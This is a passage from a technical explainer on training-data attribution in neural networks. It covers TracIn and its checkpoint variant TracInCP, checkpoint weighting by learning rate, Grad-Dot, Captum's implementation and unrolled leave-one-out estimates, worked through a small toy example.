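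Step 2 fails in networks with batch normalization, which rescales each example's values by the mean and spread of the whole batch. One example's loss then depends on the others, and the error signals mix their effects. Nautival (2026) warns in *Traceprop* against using the per-example formula in such models. Adding a test example to the batch would also shift the mean and spread, and so change the training run. The $1/b$ rule has the same problem, since the batch gradient is no longer the average of the gradients that the examples would have on their own. ResNet-type image classifiers, which Pruthi and colleagues used, normally contain batch normalization. Language models usually use layer normalization, which does not mix examples.

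### What it costs

Wang and colleagues found that, with the factored dot product, first-order scoring of GPT-2 took almost the same time as ordinary training, and second-order scoring took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each example's gradient separately. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Adam and reported 87.85 training sequences per second on a model of the same size, against 92.41 for plain training, with practically unchanged memory use. Its per-example version processed 25.58 sequences per second, 3.6 times slower than plain training, so the speedup from factoring depends heavily on how the per-example version is implemented.

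These figures are low only when there are few test examples. The weights change at every step, so every test example has to go through the model again each time. One extra sequence in a batch of 16 adds about 6% to the work, but a hundred would make scoring take several times as much compute as training.

Scoring can also take longer when a program acts on the scores. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model of about a billion weights, scored each batch of eight against a target example, and removed the lower-scoring half from the update. A step took 146 milliseconds instead of 89, though the extra time includes processing the target example and editing the gradients.

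The running total shows when in training an example mattered. Wang and colleagues tracked the scores for a mathematical text over the first 10,000 steps of GPT-2's training. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then hurt, and finally had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that such pages teach the basics of language, which a model needs to learn only once.

### Test examples that arrive later

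The procedure requires the test example before training starts. That suits a fixed benchmark, but most questions about a model's behaviour come up once people use it, so Pruthi and colleagues rejected the per-step sum as impractical. The alternative is to store each training example's gradient at every step that uses it. For GPT-2, a single gradient takes about half a gigabyte, so one pass over 100,000 examples would fill about 50 terabytes.

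Traceprop stores compressed gradients instead. Small functions attached to the model's layers copy the inputs and error signals during the normal backward pass, and Traceprop multiplies both by small random matrices. Dot products between the compressed gradients equal the true ones on average, but individual results can be off. Nautival derives a worst-case error of about 0.21 for a simpler scheme that compresses the whole gradient into 4,096 numbers, given 100,000 examples and gradients scaled to length 1. Typical errors are much smaller, but many training gradients are nearly perpendicular to the test gradient, so even a small error can make a proponent look like an opponent. Nautival gives no such bound for the factored scheme that Traceprop mainly uses.

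Nautival timed Traceprop on fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the rest of the model. On a model with a billion weights, Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time. Recording the gradients took 0.9 points of that, and the rest went to curvature statistics that plain TracIn does not use. LogIX, a package that Choe (2025) introduced in *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* for turning training code into data-valuation code, added 10.7% at its fastest setting. At 6.9 billion weights, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. Nautival could not explain why Traceprop's overhead grew, and the two runs used different number formats, so the trend beyond that size is unclear.

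dattri-LLM can also save gradients from an ordinary training run for later use. Its users wrap the existing training call and leave the training code alone, which Liu and colleagues demonstrated on the 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 with its original training program.

Each dot product in TracIn needs the test gradient at the same weights $w_t$ as the stored training gradient. Someone who has kept only the finished model can compute the test gradient only at the final weights. In the toy batch, the test gradient is −3 before the step and −1.5 after it. Using the later value halves the scores to 0.75 and 1.5, for a total of 2.25, while the true drop in test loss is 3.375. Over a long run, the test gradient also changes direction, which can change the examples' ranking.

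Nautival tested whether gradients stored during training outperform gradients from the finished model. The test used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 1,000 sentences and compared the scores from each method with the results of retraining on 500 random subsets. The correlation was 0.087 (standard deviation 0.049) for the stored gradients and 0.031 (standard deviation 0.067) for the finished model's gradients. Nautival concludes only that the stored gradients are no worse. Computing the test gradient at earlier points in training requires saved copies of the weights, which can also be used to recompute the training gradients.

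## The checkpoint sum: which checkpoints, how many, and what weights

Someone who wants to explain a prediction usually has the finished model, the training data and perhaps a few checkpoints, and TracInCP is the version of TracIn that works from these. For each training example, it takes the dot product of the example's gradient with the test gradient at each checkpoint, multiplies it by a weight, and sums the results over the checkpoints.

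### From every step to a few checkpoints

Suppose a run saved $k$ checkpoints, at steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$. Between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$, the steps that used $z$ add this much to its TracIn score:

$$\sum_{\substack{t_{i-1} \le t < t_i \\ z \in B_t}} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; \nabla\ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z)$$

The weights $w_t$ from the middle of the interval are gone. Pruthi and colleagues get round this with three assumptions:

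- SGD visits every training example exactly once between two checkpoints, so the sum has a single term.
- The learning rate stays constant between two checkpoints, so $\eta_t$ becomes one number, $\eta_i$.
- The weights at the first checkpoint after the visit can stand in for the weights at the visit.

Each interval then contributes one dot product, taken at the checkpoint that closes it. Write $g_{t_i}$ and $g'_{t_i}$ for the training and test gradients at that checkpoint. Without the constant $1/b$, which Pruthi and colleagues leave out, the score is

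$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g'_{t_i} \cdot g_{t_i}$$

Pruthi et al. assume that SGD visits each training example once between checkpoints, but their own experiments break this assumption. They trained an ImageNet classifier on 1.28 million images and scored it at epochs 30, 60 and 90, so SGD visited each image about 30 times between checkpoints. They write that only an approximate version of Lemma 3.1 needs the assumption and that the sum is a useful measure without it. When the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the missing factor of 30 is the same for all of them and doesn't change the ranking. Language-model pretraining breaks the assumption in the opposite way. SGD visits most of the text only once in a run with many checkpoints, so TracInCP scores an example at every checkpoint even though SGD visited it in only one interval.

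When either of the first two assumptions fails, it mostly changes how much each checkpoint should count, and better checkpoint weights can correct for that. When the third fails, the dot products themselves change. If checkpoints are 30 epochs apart, the parameters used to compute an example's gradient may come from 30 epochs after the model trained on it. If the example had a large gradient while the model was learning it and a small one afterwards, the sum then uses the small one, and reweighting the checkpoints can't recover the large one.

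### What the checkpoint version ignores

Unlike TracIn, TracInCP doesn't need a record of which examples went into which batch. In a footnote, Pruthi and colleagues call this an improvement "in a sense" on the idealized definition, because another run would visit the data in a different order. The order still affects the scores through the checkpoint's weights. The toy run trains on A = 2 and then B = 4, and ends its epoch at a weight of 2.5. If it trained on B first, it would end at 2, and the end-of-epoch scores would be different.

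TracInCP gives identical examples identical scores. In the toy run with two copies of A, which TracIn-Ideal scored differently, the epoch ends at a weight of 1.5. There the test gradient is −1.5 and each copy's gradient is −0.5, so TracInCP gives each copy 0.375. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that identical examples always have the same expected TracIn score, averaged over the randomness of training, and conclude that TracInCP comes closer to this expected influence than TracIn does. They add that it routinely outperforms TracIn on many tasks. But an auditor who wants to know what happened in one particular run would need the difference between the two copies in that run, which TracInCP removes.

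TracInCP can also score examples that were never in the training set, because the formula needs only a gradient at a checkpoint. The score then estimates how a visit at each checkpoint would have changed the test loss, though Pruthi and colleagues note that such an example had no effect on the run that produced the checkpoints. The estimate is still first-order, so it can have the wrong sign. For example, at the weight of 2.5, C = 5 scores as a proponent, but a real step on it overshoots and raises the test loss.

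### What a badly placed checkpoint does

A program could save the weight at three points in the toy run, and each gives a different result. The learning rate is 0.5 and the test example is 3, as before.

| Source of the score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True drop in test loss (TracIn-Ideal) | 2.5 | 1.875 | 4.375 |
| TracIn, with gradients at each visit | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Checkpoint at the start, $w = 0$ | 3 | 6 | 9 |
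| Checkpoint between the steps, $w = 1$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Checkpoint at the end of the epoch, $w = 2.5$ | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The standard recipe uses the last row. At 2.5 the test gradient is −0.5 and A's gradient is +0.5, so A scores 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125. This makes A a mild opponent under TracInCP, even though the step on A produced more than half of the drop in the test loss. B scores 0.375, a fifth of its true share. The two scores sum to 0.25, while the test loss actually dropped by 4.375, because the model has nearly fitted the test example by the end of the epoch.

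The checkpoint score of −0.125 approximates the effect of another step on A in the next epoch. Training began at 0, and the step on A pulled the weight up towards 2 and so towards the test example at 3. At 2.5 the weight has passed A, so a further step on A would pull it back to 2.25 and raise the test loss from 0.125 to 0.281, an increase of 0.156. The score predicts an increase of 0.125, which has the right sign and about the right size. As a measure of A's past contribution, the score has the wrong sign.

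The checkpoint at $w = 1$ does better, correctly scoring both examples as proponents. It still ranks B well above A, because training visited A earlier, when the test gradient was longer.

### Weights for uneven gaps and changing learning rates

The weight $\eta_i$ in the TracInCP formula treats each interval as one visit at one learning rate. Real runs save checkpoints at irregular times and change the learning rate as they go. A more general weight follows from the sum over steps if one assumption holds, that the gradients barely move within an interval. The dot product at the checkpoint can then come out in front of the sum:

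$$\sum_{\substack{t_{i-1} \le t < t_i \\ z \in B_t}} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; \nabla\ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_t, z) \;\approx\; \Bigg(\sum_{\substack{t_{i-1} \le t < t_i \\ z \in B_t}} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\Bigg)\; \nabla\ell(w_{t_i}, z') \cdot \nabla\ell(w_{t_i}, z)$$

The bracket still depends on which steps used $z$. If the data come in random order, a given example is in the batch with probability $b/n$ at each step, so the bracket is on average

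$$\omega_i = \sum_{t_{i-1} \le t < t_i} \frac{b}{n} \cdot \frac{\eta_t}{b} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t_{i-1} \le t < t_i} \eta_t$$

The weight of a checkpoint is therefore the sum of the learning rates over all steps since the previous checkpoint, divided by the number of training examples. An epoch has $n/b$ steps, so for one epoch at a constant rate the weight is $(n/b) \times \eta / n = \eta/b$, the factor from the minibatch rule. In the toy run, two steps at a learning rate of 0.5 over two examples give 1/2 = 0.5, the weight in the table above. The batch size cancels out of the general rule, so the rule also holds for a run that changes its batch size halfway. It also covers intervals shorter than an epoch, as in language-model pretraining. For these intervals, it gives each example its average share over random data orders.

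Suppose a run has 10,000 examples in batches of 100 and saves checkpoints after epochs 2, 10 and 20. The learning rate is 0.1 up to epoch 10 and 0.01 after that.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Learning rate | Weight $\omega_i$ | Share under $\omega_i$ | Share under $\eta_i$ | Share under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 2 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 18% | 48% | 33% |
| Epoch 10 | 800 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 73% | 48% | 33% |
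| Epoch 20 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 9% | 5% | 33% |

The paper's $\eta_i$ correctly accounts for changes in the learning rate between checkpoints but ignores the lengths of the gaps. Averaging the learning rate over the epochs since the last checkpoint handles a rate that changes within an interval, but it also ignores gap length. With one checkpoint per epoch, the epoch average and $\omega_i$ give identical shares. With longer and uneven gaps, the average must be multiplied by the number of epochs it covers.

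When checkpoints are evenly spaced, $\eta_i$ is nearly as good a weight as $\omega_i$. Pruthi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier for 270 epochs, with a checkpoint every 30 epochs. The learning rate was 0.1 for most of the first 90 epochs and fell tenfold at epochs 90, 180 and 240. Both rules give the first three of the nine checkpoints about 90% of the total weight. Equal weights give them a third and count the last checkpoint as much as the first, instead of about a thousandth as much.

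Even so, Pruthi and colleagues found that equal weights gave similar results on this model when they tested whether self-influence ranks mislabelled images first, so they left out the learning rate for simplicity. One likely explanation is that the gradients shrank along with the learning rate. The network eventually fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, so few gradients were still large at the late checkpoints, and those terms added little under any weighting. Most language models stop training well before they fit their data and keep large gradients to the end, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that equal weights are safe for them.

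Without the learning rate, the score is also no longer in units of loss. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, use an unweighted checkpoint sum in FG-Trac, a system that keeps a tamper-evident log of how a training run used each record. On a small CIFAR-10 network, one photograph of a deer scored between 8.85 and 12.14 on the other deer images it helped most. These numbers can't be drops in loss, since a ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a loss of about 2.3. The network trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 in batches of 128, so under plain SGD the weights $\omega_i$ for the whole run add up to less than 0.001, and the photograph would have lowered the loss on another deer image by less than 0.01. In a trial on brain scans, one participant's net influence score was 7,486.968. An unweighted sum can still rank examples,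 but people who look up their own records can't tell whether a score like this is large.

Weights cannot correct for a badly placed checkpoint. In the toy run, $\omega_1$ is exactly right, but A still scores −0.125. Large values of $\omega_i$ are a reason for suspicion, because they come from long stretches at a high learning rate, where the gradients are most likely to have changed.

### Which checkpoints to use

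Pruthi and colleagues tested the choice of checkpoints on their MNIST digit classifier, for which they had the first-order sum over every training step. For 100 test examples, they correlated TracInCP scores from various sets of checkpoints with the per-step scores. A single checkpoint from the middle of training correlated better than the last checkpoint. Adding checkpoints raised the correlation, especially when they came from stretches where the loss was falling fast. A set chosen that way also correlated better than the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints. They explain that the loss flattens late in training, so the gradients there are small.

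That experiment measures how well a few checkpoints reproduce the full sum, which is the right test of this approximation. It uses one small network, and the reference is also a first-order estimate, so it contains the errors that TracIn makes at every step too.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey similarly says that a few checkpoints where the loss on the *test example* changes a lot generally outperform a larger number of evenly spaced ones. This criterion follows TracIn-Ideal more closely than overall loss does, since TracIn-Ideal divides up the drop in one example's loss, and that drop may come at an unusual time. If a model learns to recognize zucchinis in epoch 5 and seatbelts in epoch 40, the two need different checkpoints. But each test example then gets its own set, so a program that stores training gradients in advance has to store them for every candidate checkpoint. The criterion may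 also miss intervals where the test loss rose and fell by large amounts but ended where it began.

The same two researchers used a simpler method in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), spacing the checkpoints evenly and choosing how many to use based on the available compute. They consider it an advantage of TracIn and TracInCP that users have to choose only the set of checkpoints. Even spacing also doesn't require inspecting the loss curve, and it leaves less room to pick checkpoints that happen to give favorable results.

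Different checkpoints carry different information. Pruthi and colleagues gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence at epochs 30, 150 and 270 separately. They then counted how many mislabelled images from each true class were in the top tenth of each ranking. There were more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150. They think the model learned to recognize different classes at different times. If so, a ranking from a single checkpoint is skewed toward whichever classes the model was learning at that moment, and two people who choose different checkpoints could draw different conclusions about the same dataset.

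Pruthi and colleagues suggest choosing checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. They would avoid the beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, and the time after convergence, when the gradients are tiny and add little, though they did not test this advice about the two ends of training in a separate experiment. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024), which adapts TracIn to models that generate images by removing noise, gives the same advice. It also reports that some training images had an unusually long gradient at one particular checkpoint. When the sum included that checkpoint, these images appeared influential for many different test images and outweighed the earlier checkpoints. Rescaling the gradients to the same length reduced the problem.

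Rescaling every gradient to the same length makes it more important to leave out checkpoints from the end of training, where the loss is flat. These checkpoints do little harm to an ordinary sum because their gradients are short, but after rescaling they count as much as checkpoints from when the loss was falling steeply.

The advice to skip the early checkpoints is hard to reconcile with TracIn's aim of dividing the total drop in loss among the training examples. In most runs the loss falls fastest in the first few epochs, when the gradients are least stable, so a sum that omits them explains the later learning but misses the largest part of the drop. This may not matter for a question about what distinguishes one zucchini from another, since early training mostly teaches a model things it could have learned from nearly any example. For the scores to add up to the whole drop, the sum needs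 to include the early checkpoints, spaced closely enough that the gradients change little from one to the next.

Wang and colleagues, who compute the sum during training, warn that the checkpoint version may deviate significantly from the per-step sum and that its results depend heavily on which checkpoints the user picks. Both points are fair, but their method requires having the test example before training starts.

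### How many, and what they cost

Published work uses few checkpoints. Besides the three on ImageNet and nine on CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues used six evenly spaced ones for a text classifier trained for 60 epochs on DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries. For a model of California house prices trained for 200 epochs, they used the checkpoint from every 20th epoch. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used four, at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 on its smallest dataset. FG-Trac uses three, chosen after substantial drops in validation loss, which leaves out the noisy start and the flat end of training.

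None of these numbers comes from an experiment that asked how many are enough. They mostly reflect cost, which has several parts.

The first is gradient computation. Every checkpoint needs a gradient for every training example, so $k$ checkpoints take $k$ passes over the data. Three passes over ImageNet require 3.84 million image gradients, about a thirtieth of the roughly 115 million computed in 90 epochs of training, plus the overhead of keeping the gradients separate. For a language model that reads its pretraining text only once, a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as the whole pretraining run, and ten take ten times as much. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that TracIn, restricted to a set of checkpoints, can score each example only at the checkpoint that follows its batch. TracInCP scores every example at every checkpoint, so it is slower in proportion to the number of checkpoints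 per epoch.

Comparing the gradients takes additional compute, which Chen and colleagues give for their system as proportional to the product of the numbers of checkpoints, test examples, training examples and weights. Many users reduce the size of the gradient because the compute grows with the number of weights. FG-Trac, like most of the demonstrations in the 2020 paper, uses only the last layer. Wang and colleagues object that this may bias the scores, citing earlier work in which different examples had large, opposing effects in the last layer that cancelled out.

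Measured overheads vary a lot. With FG-Trac's logging on, an epoch of the small CIFAR-10 network took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, while epochs on two sets of brain scans took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long as without it. Those figures include the time for both logging and computing gradients.

A checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes in two-byte numbers. Stored gradients take far more space than the checkpoints they come from. Pruthi and colleagues compressed each ImageNet gradient to 1,472 numbers, which makes about 23 gigabytes for three checkpoints in four-byte numbers. Uncompressed gradients for all of the network's roughly 25 million weights would have taken nearly 400 terabytes. Once the gradients are stored, scoring a new test example takes little computation. Pruthi and colleagues suggest joining a training example's gradients from all the checkpoints into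 one long vector and doing the same for the test example. If each checkpoint's part of one vector is multiplied by its weight $\omega_i$, the dot product of the two vectors is the whole checkpoint sum, and standard nearest-neighbour software can quickly find the top proponents.

Intermediate checkpoints are not available for many models. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for data attribution, advise that methods that unroll training can cover only the fine-tuning stage of open models such as Llama and Qwen, because their developers released only the final weights. The same limit applies to TracInCP, which also needs intermediate checkpoints. People who fine-tune such a model themselves can save as many checkpoints as they want.

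### The last checkpoint alone

When only the final weights $w_T$ are available, the sum shrinks to one term, the final-checkpoint dot product or Grad-Dot:

$$\text{Grad-Dot}(z, z') = \nabla\ell(w_T, z) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_T, z')$$

With a single checkpoint, the learning rate scales every score equally and can't change the ranking, so Grad-Dot omits it. In the toy run, Grad-Dot gives A −0.25 and B 0.75, twice the scores in the last row of the toy table. Pruthi and colleagues warn that running TracInCP on only the final model could give noisy results. At that point most gradients are small, and the few examples the model still gets wrong have the largest gradients and rank near the top of every list.

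Comparisons often include Grad-Dot under the name TracIn. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) defines TracIn as an equally weighted average over evenly spaced checkpoints, but uses only the last checkpoint to save computing time. It does the same for every other method it tests, which keeps the comparison even. However, a weak "TracIn" result in such a table is a result for Grad-Dot, and is little evidence about how a sum over well-chosen checkpoints would perform.

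Grad-Dot's natural use is to predict how one more training step would change the finished model, and the same paper tests almost exactly that. For each query text, its researchers trained a finished GPT-2 model for one extra step on the 128 training examples that a method ranked highest, then measured how much more probable the query text became. The gain was 4.66% for Grad-Dot's picks and 0.39% for random ones, so the dot product does find examples that help. Three methods that correct for the curvature of the loss or for correlations between gradients did better, with gains of 5.54%, 6.34% and 7.77%. One possible reason is that the extra step used the original training settings, under which the weights need not move straight along the gradient. A joint step on 128 examples can also differ from the sum of 128 small ones.

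### How the Captum library sets the weights

Captum, an open-source library for interpreting PyTorch models, includes an implementation of TracInCP. For each checkpoint, it calls a loading function that copies the saved weights into the model and returns a number. Captum multiplies the dot products by that number and adds the results over the checkpoints. The documentation describes the number as the learning rate, "if it is saved". The code doesn't add up the learning rates since the previous checkpoint or divide by $n$ or $b$. Captum therefore implements the paper's formula and leaves the user to supply a sensible $\eta_i$.

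That leaves room for two mistakes. The first is to assume that every checkpoint file contains a learning rate. A file that holds only the weights does not, so users of the default loading function should check what it returns for their own files. The second can occur when the learning rate changes. In the paper, $\eta_i$ is the rate used *before* checkpoint $i$. If the training program cuts the rate tenfold at the end of epoch 90 and then saves the checkpoint, the file may hold the new rate, in which case the last interval at the high rate gets a tenth of its proper weight.

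Both are easy to fix because Captum accepts any loading function. A user can write one that looks up $\omega_i$ in a table and returns it instead of the learning rate. The lookup should use file names, not positions, because Captum sorts the files by name when given a folder.

Captum's running time grows with the number of checkpoints times the number of batches. Its standard scoring method goes through the training data batch by batch and reloads every checkpoint for each batch. Scoring 1.28 million images in batches of 1,000 with three checkpoints therefore takes 3,840 loads. For self-influence, an option processes all the batches for one checkpoint before moving to the next, so each checkpoint loads only once. The documentation recommends this option for large models, which take long to load.

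### A working procedure

The following steps suit someone who controls the training run and wants to explain predictions later.

1. *Decide which question the scores should answer.* To predict what more training on an example would do to the finished model, the last checkpoint is the right place to take the gradients, as the toy run and the extra-step test on GPT-2 both suggest. To explain how the model came to its present loss on the test example, the sum needs checkpoints from the time when that loss fell.

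2. *Save more checkpoints than the scoring will use, and log the learning rate at every step.* Save often in the early epochs, when the weights change quickly. This step rests on nothing more than the fact that nobody can recover a missing checkpoint without repeating the run. Deleting the surplus is easy.

3. *Plot the loss and choose from the falling part.* Compute the test example's loss at every checkpoint, or the validation loss if there are many test examples. Choose more checkpoints where it falls faster, and leave out the flat end. This has the best support of all the steps, from the MNIST correlations and from Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, though the MNIST evidence comes from one small network. Leaving out the unstable start rests on the experience of the people who recommend it, and it conflicts with the aim of explaining the whole drop.

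4. *Weight each checkpoint by the sum of the learning rates since the last one, divided by $n$.* If the run dropped some checkpoints in step 3, the sum runs from the previous one in use. The derivation supports this weight for plain SGD, and no experiment described above compares it with $\eta_i$. On CIFAR-10, equal weights did about as well as learning rates, so the choice may matter little for rankings in a network that fits its data. It does matter for uneven gaps and for anyone who wants scores in units of loss.

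5. *Compare the total with the real drop in test loss.* The scores of all training examples should add up to roughly the fall in the test loss over the stretch that the checkpoints cover. Checking this takes no per-example gradients. With the weights $\omega_i$, the total is
$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big(\sum_{t_{i-1} \le t < t_i} \eta_t\Big)\; \nabla\ell(w_{t_i}, z') \cdot \bar{g}_i$$
where $\bar{g}_i$ is the average training gradient at checkpoint $i$, which ordinary backpropagation computes in one pass over the data, or estimates from a large sample. In the toy run the check exposes the checkpoint at the end of the epoch, where the total is 0.25 against a true drop of 4.375. It passes the checkpoint at $w = 1$, whose total of 4 is close, even though that checkpoint divides the credit badly between A and B. A total far above the real drop can also come from the first-order error, which more checkpoints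 won't remove.

6. *Store the dot products for each checkpoint separately and recompute the ranking without each one in turn.* This costs almost nothing once the gradients exist. If the top proponents change when one checkpoint leaves the sum, or if the same few examples lead the list for unrelated test examples, a long gradient at a single checkpoint is probably responsible. The diffusion-model study saw that pattern, and the change in class mix on CIFAR-10 is a reason to expect some movement even when nothing has gone wrong. How much movement is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and it depends on whether someone will act on the first ten names or only read through the first thousand.

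## What removing an example would change

In the toy run, TracIn-Ideal credits A = 2 with reducing the test loss by 2.5 and B = 4 with reducing it by 1.875. To remove A, we skip its step and repeat the rest of the run. The weight then stays at 0 until the step on B moves it to 2, and the final test loss is 0.5 instead of 0.125. Removing A therefore raises the final test loss by 0.375, less than a sixth of its credit. Removing B leaves the weight at 1 and the test loss at 2, a rise of 1.875. This equals B's credit because B's step was the last one.

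The step on A moved the weight by 1, but the step on B halved that change. At a learning rate of 0.5, a step on B takes any weight $w$ to $0.5w + 2$, so two runs with weights of 0 and 1 before the step have weights of 2 and 2.5 after it. The remaining difference of 0.5 had little effect because the weight was already close to 3.

The two effects add up to 2.25, but skipping both steps leaves the test loss at 4.5, which is 4.375 higher than with both steps. Unlike the TracIn-Ideal credits, leave-one-out effects don't necessarily add up to the effect of removing all the examples together.

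*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the term trajectory-specific leave-one-out for an experiment that drops an example from one training step and repeats the rest of the run with the same starting weights and batches. Hara and colleagues had earlier defined a version that drops the example from every step that used it. In both definitions, the other gradients in the batch keep their original weight. Ordinary retraining would also shuffle the data differently, which would mix the effect of the removal with random variation. Measuring the effect exactly takes one new run per example, which Hara and colleagues consider demanding even for about 100 examples.

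### Following a removal to the end of the run

Hara and colleagues' SGD-influence estimates the effect from the original run alone. Suppose step $s$ used example $z$ in a batch of $b$. Write $\tilde w_t$ for the weights of the run that dropped $z$ at that step. Right after the step, the two runs differ by the missing share of the update:

$$\tilde w_{s+1} - w_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(w_s, z)$$

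From then on both runs train on the same batches, but from different weights, so their gradients differ too. To first order, the difference between the two batch gradients is $H_t(\tilde w_t - w_t)$. Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the *training batch* at step $t$, whereas earlier sections used the symbol for the test loss. Each later step therefore multiplies the gap by a matrix:

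$$\tilde w_{t+1} - w_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,(\tilde w_t - w_t)$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeating this up to the end of the run and multiplying by the final test gradient gives the estimated rise in the test loss:

$$\ell(\tilde w_T, z') - \ell(w_T, z') \approx \frac{\eta_s}{b}\; \nabla\ell(w_T, z')^\top \big[(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\big]\, \nabla\ell(w_s, z)$$

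Researchers call this unrolling because it differentiates through the later training steps one by one. If the run used $z$ in several epochs, Hara and colleagues sum one such term for each time the run used it.

In the toy run, the final test gradient is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. For A, the training gradient was −2 and the one later step contributes a factor of 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The estimate for A is therefore 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0.5 × (−2) = 0.25. B has no later step, so its estimate is 0.5 × (−0.5) × (−3) = 0.75.

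| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn-Ideal | 2.5 | 1.875 |
| TracIn | 3 | 3 |
| Actual rise in final test loss when the step is dropped | 0.375 | 1.875 |
| Unrolled estimate of that rise | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The unrolled estimates are still too low, even though unrolling gets the change in the weight exactly right here, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. The final weight is 2 without A and 1 without B. The error arises when the formula multiplies the change in weight by the test gradient at 2.5, which leaves out the gradient's growth as the weight moves back from there. The missing term is half the square of the change in weight, 0.125 for A and 1.125 for B, and adding it gives the exact values, 0.375 and 1.875. The gaps are this large because one example is half of the toy data. In a training set of 50,000, dropping one example usually moves the weights much less,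 unless later steps amplify the change.

### Two differences from TracIn

TracIn's term for the same step is $\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla\ell(w_s, z')^\top \nabla\ell(w_s, z)$. It replaces the matrix product in the unrolled formula with the identity and evaluates the test gradient at that step instead of at the end of training.

Both changes alter the vector that multiplies the training gradient. In TracIn, this vector describes how a small shift in the weights would change the test loss at that point in training. In the unrolled formula, the vector is the final test gradient times the product, which describes how the same shift would change the test loss at the end of the run. For the step on A, the two vectors are −3 and −0.25, a twelvefold difference.

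For the last step of a run there is no product, so the two methods differ only in where they take the test gradient. TracIn takes it before the step on B, where it is −2, and unrolling takes it after the step, where it is −0.5. The resulting estimates are 3 and 0.75, and their average is exactly the true value, 1.875, again because the loss is quadratic.

Hara and colleagues compute the scores by going through the run backwards. During training, a program saves the weights, the learning rate and the list of examples in the batch at every step. Afterwards it starts with $u$ equal to the final test gradient and does the following for each step, from the last to the first:

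1. It gives every example in the batch $\eta_t/b$ times the dot product of $u$ and that example's gradient.
2. It replaces $u$ by $u - \eta_t H_t u$.

In the toy run, $u$ starts at −0.5, which gives B a score of 0.75. It then becomes −0.25, which gives A a score of 0.25. The program computes $H_t u$ by differentiating the dot product of $u$ and the batch gradient, so it never writes out the Hessian. One backward pass through the training run scores all the training examples for one test example. Storage is the harder part, because saving GPT-2's weights at each of 10,000 steps would take 5 terabytes at half a gigabyte per copy.

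The proven bounds on the error are weak. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere, Hara and colleagues bound the error in the final weights, but the bound is about as large as the largest change the removal could cause. For other losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later derived a bound that does not depend on the number of steps, but it assumes that the learning rate shrinks in a set way and makes further assumptions about training. Deng and colleagues found that in practice the error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps that remain.

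### The additivity objection

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) objects that TracIn omits the product that carries a change through later training steps. TracIn's score is a sum over steps, so the order of the terms does not affect it. If the loss changes at only one step, the sum has a single term, even though the change also affects every later step.

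Their derivation starts from the fact that the final weights are the initial weights minus the sum of all the updates. Give the loss on $z$ slightly more weight in every batch that contains it, and let $d_t$ be the rate at which $w_t$ changes as a result. Each update then changes for two reasons. The gradient of $z$ counts for more, and the whole batch gradient comes from weights that have already moved. For plain SGD this gives

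$$d_T = -\sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z) \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t H_t\, d_t$$

TracIn keeps the first sum and omits the second. For A in the toy run, the first sum is 1, the distance the step on A moved the weight. The second subtracts 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, the part the step on B overwrote. Expanding the recursion step by step gives the same matrix product as Hara's formula.

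The objection is correct if a TracIn score is supposed to predict the effect of removing or reweighting an example. Pruthi and colleagues instead use the score to account for the drop in loss during one run, which doesn't require a second sum. A's step lowered the test loss by 2.5 in this run, regardless of what B's step would have done in another.

The argument about duplicates is easy to check by training the toy run on ten copies of A and nothing else. The weight ends at 1.998 and the test loss falls from 4.5 to 0.502. Removing one copy raises the final loss by only 0.002, so the ten leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.02, while the total drop in loss is almost 4. Unrolling also leaves nearly all of the drop unattributed, because it estimates the same small effects.

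Pruthi and colleagues also interpret the checkpoint sum as the effect of extra visits to an example at each checkpoint, and the defence works less well for this second reading. An extra visit at the first checkpoint would change all the later weights, but the sum includes only the immediate drop in loss. TracInCP is then a counterfactual estimate too, so the objection applies.

### How long a forecast lasts

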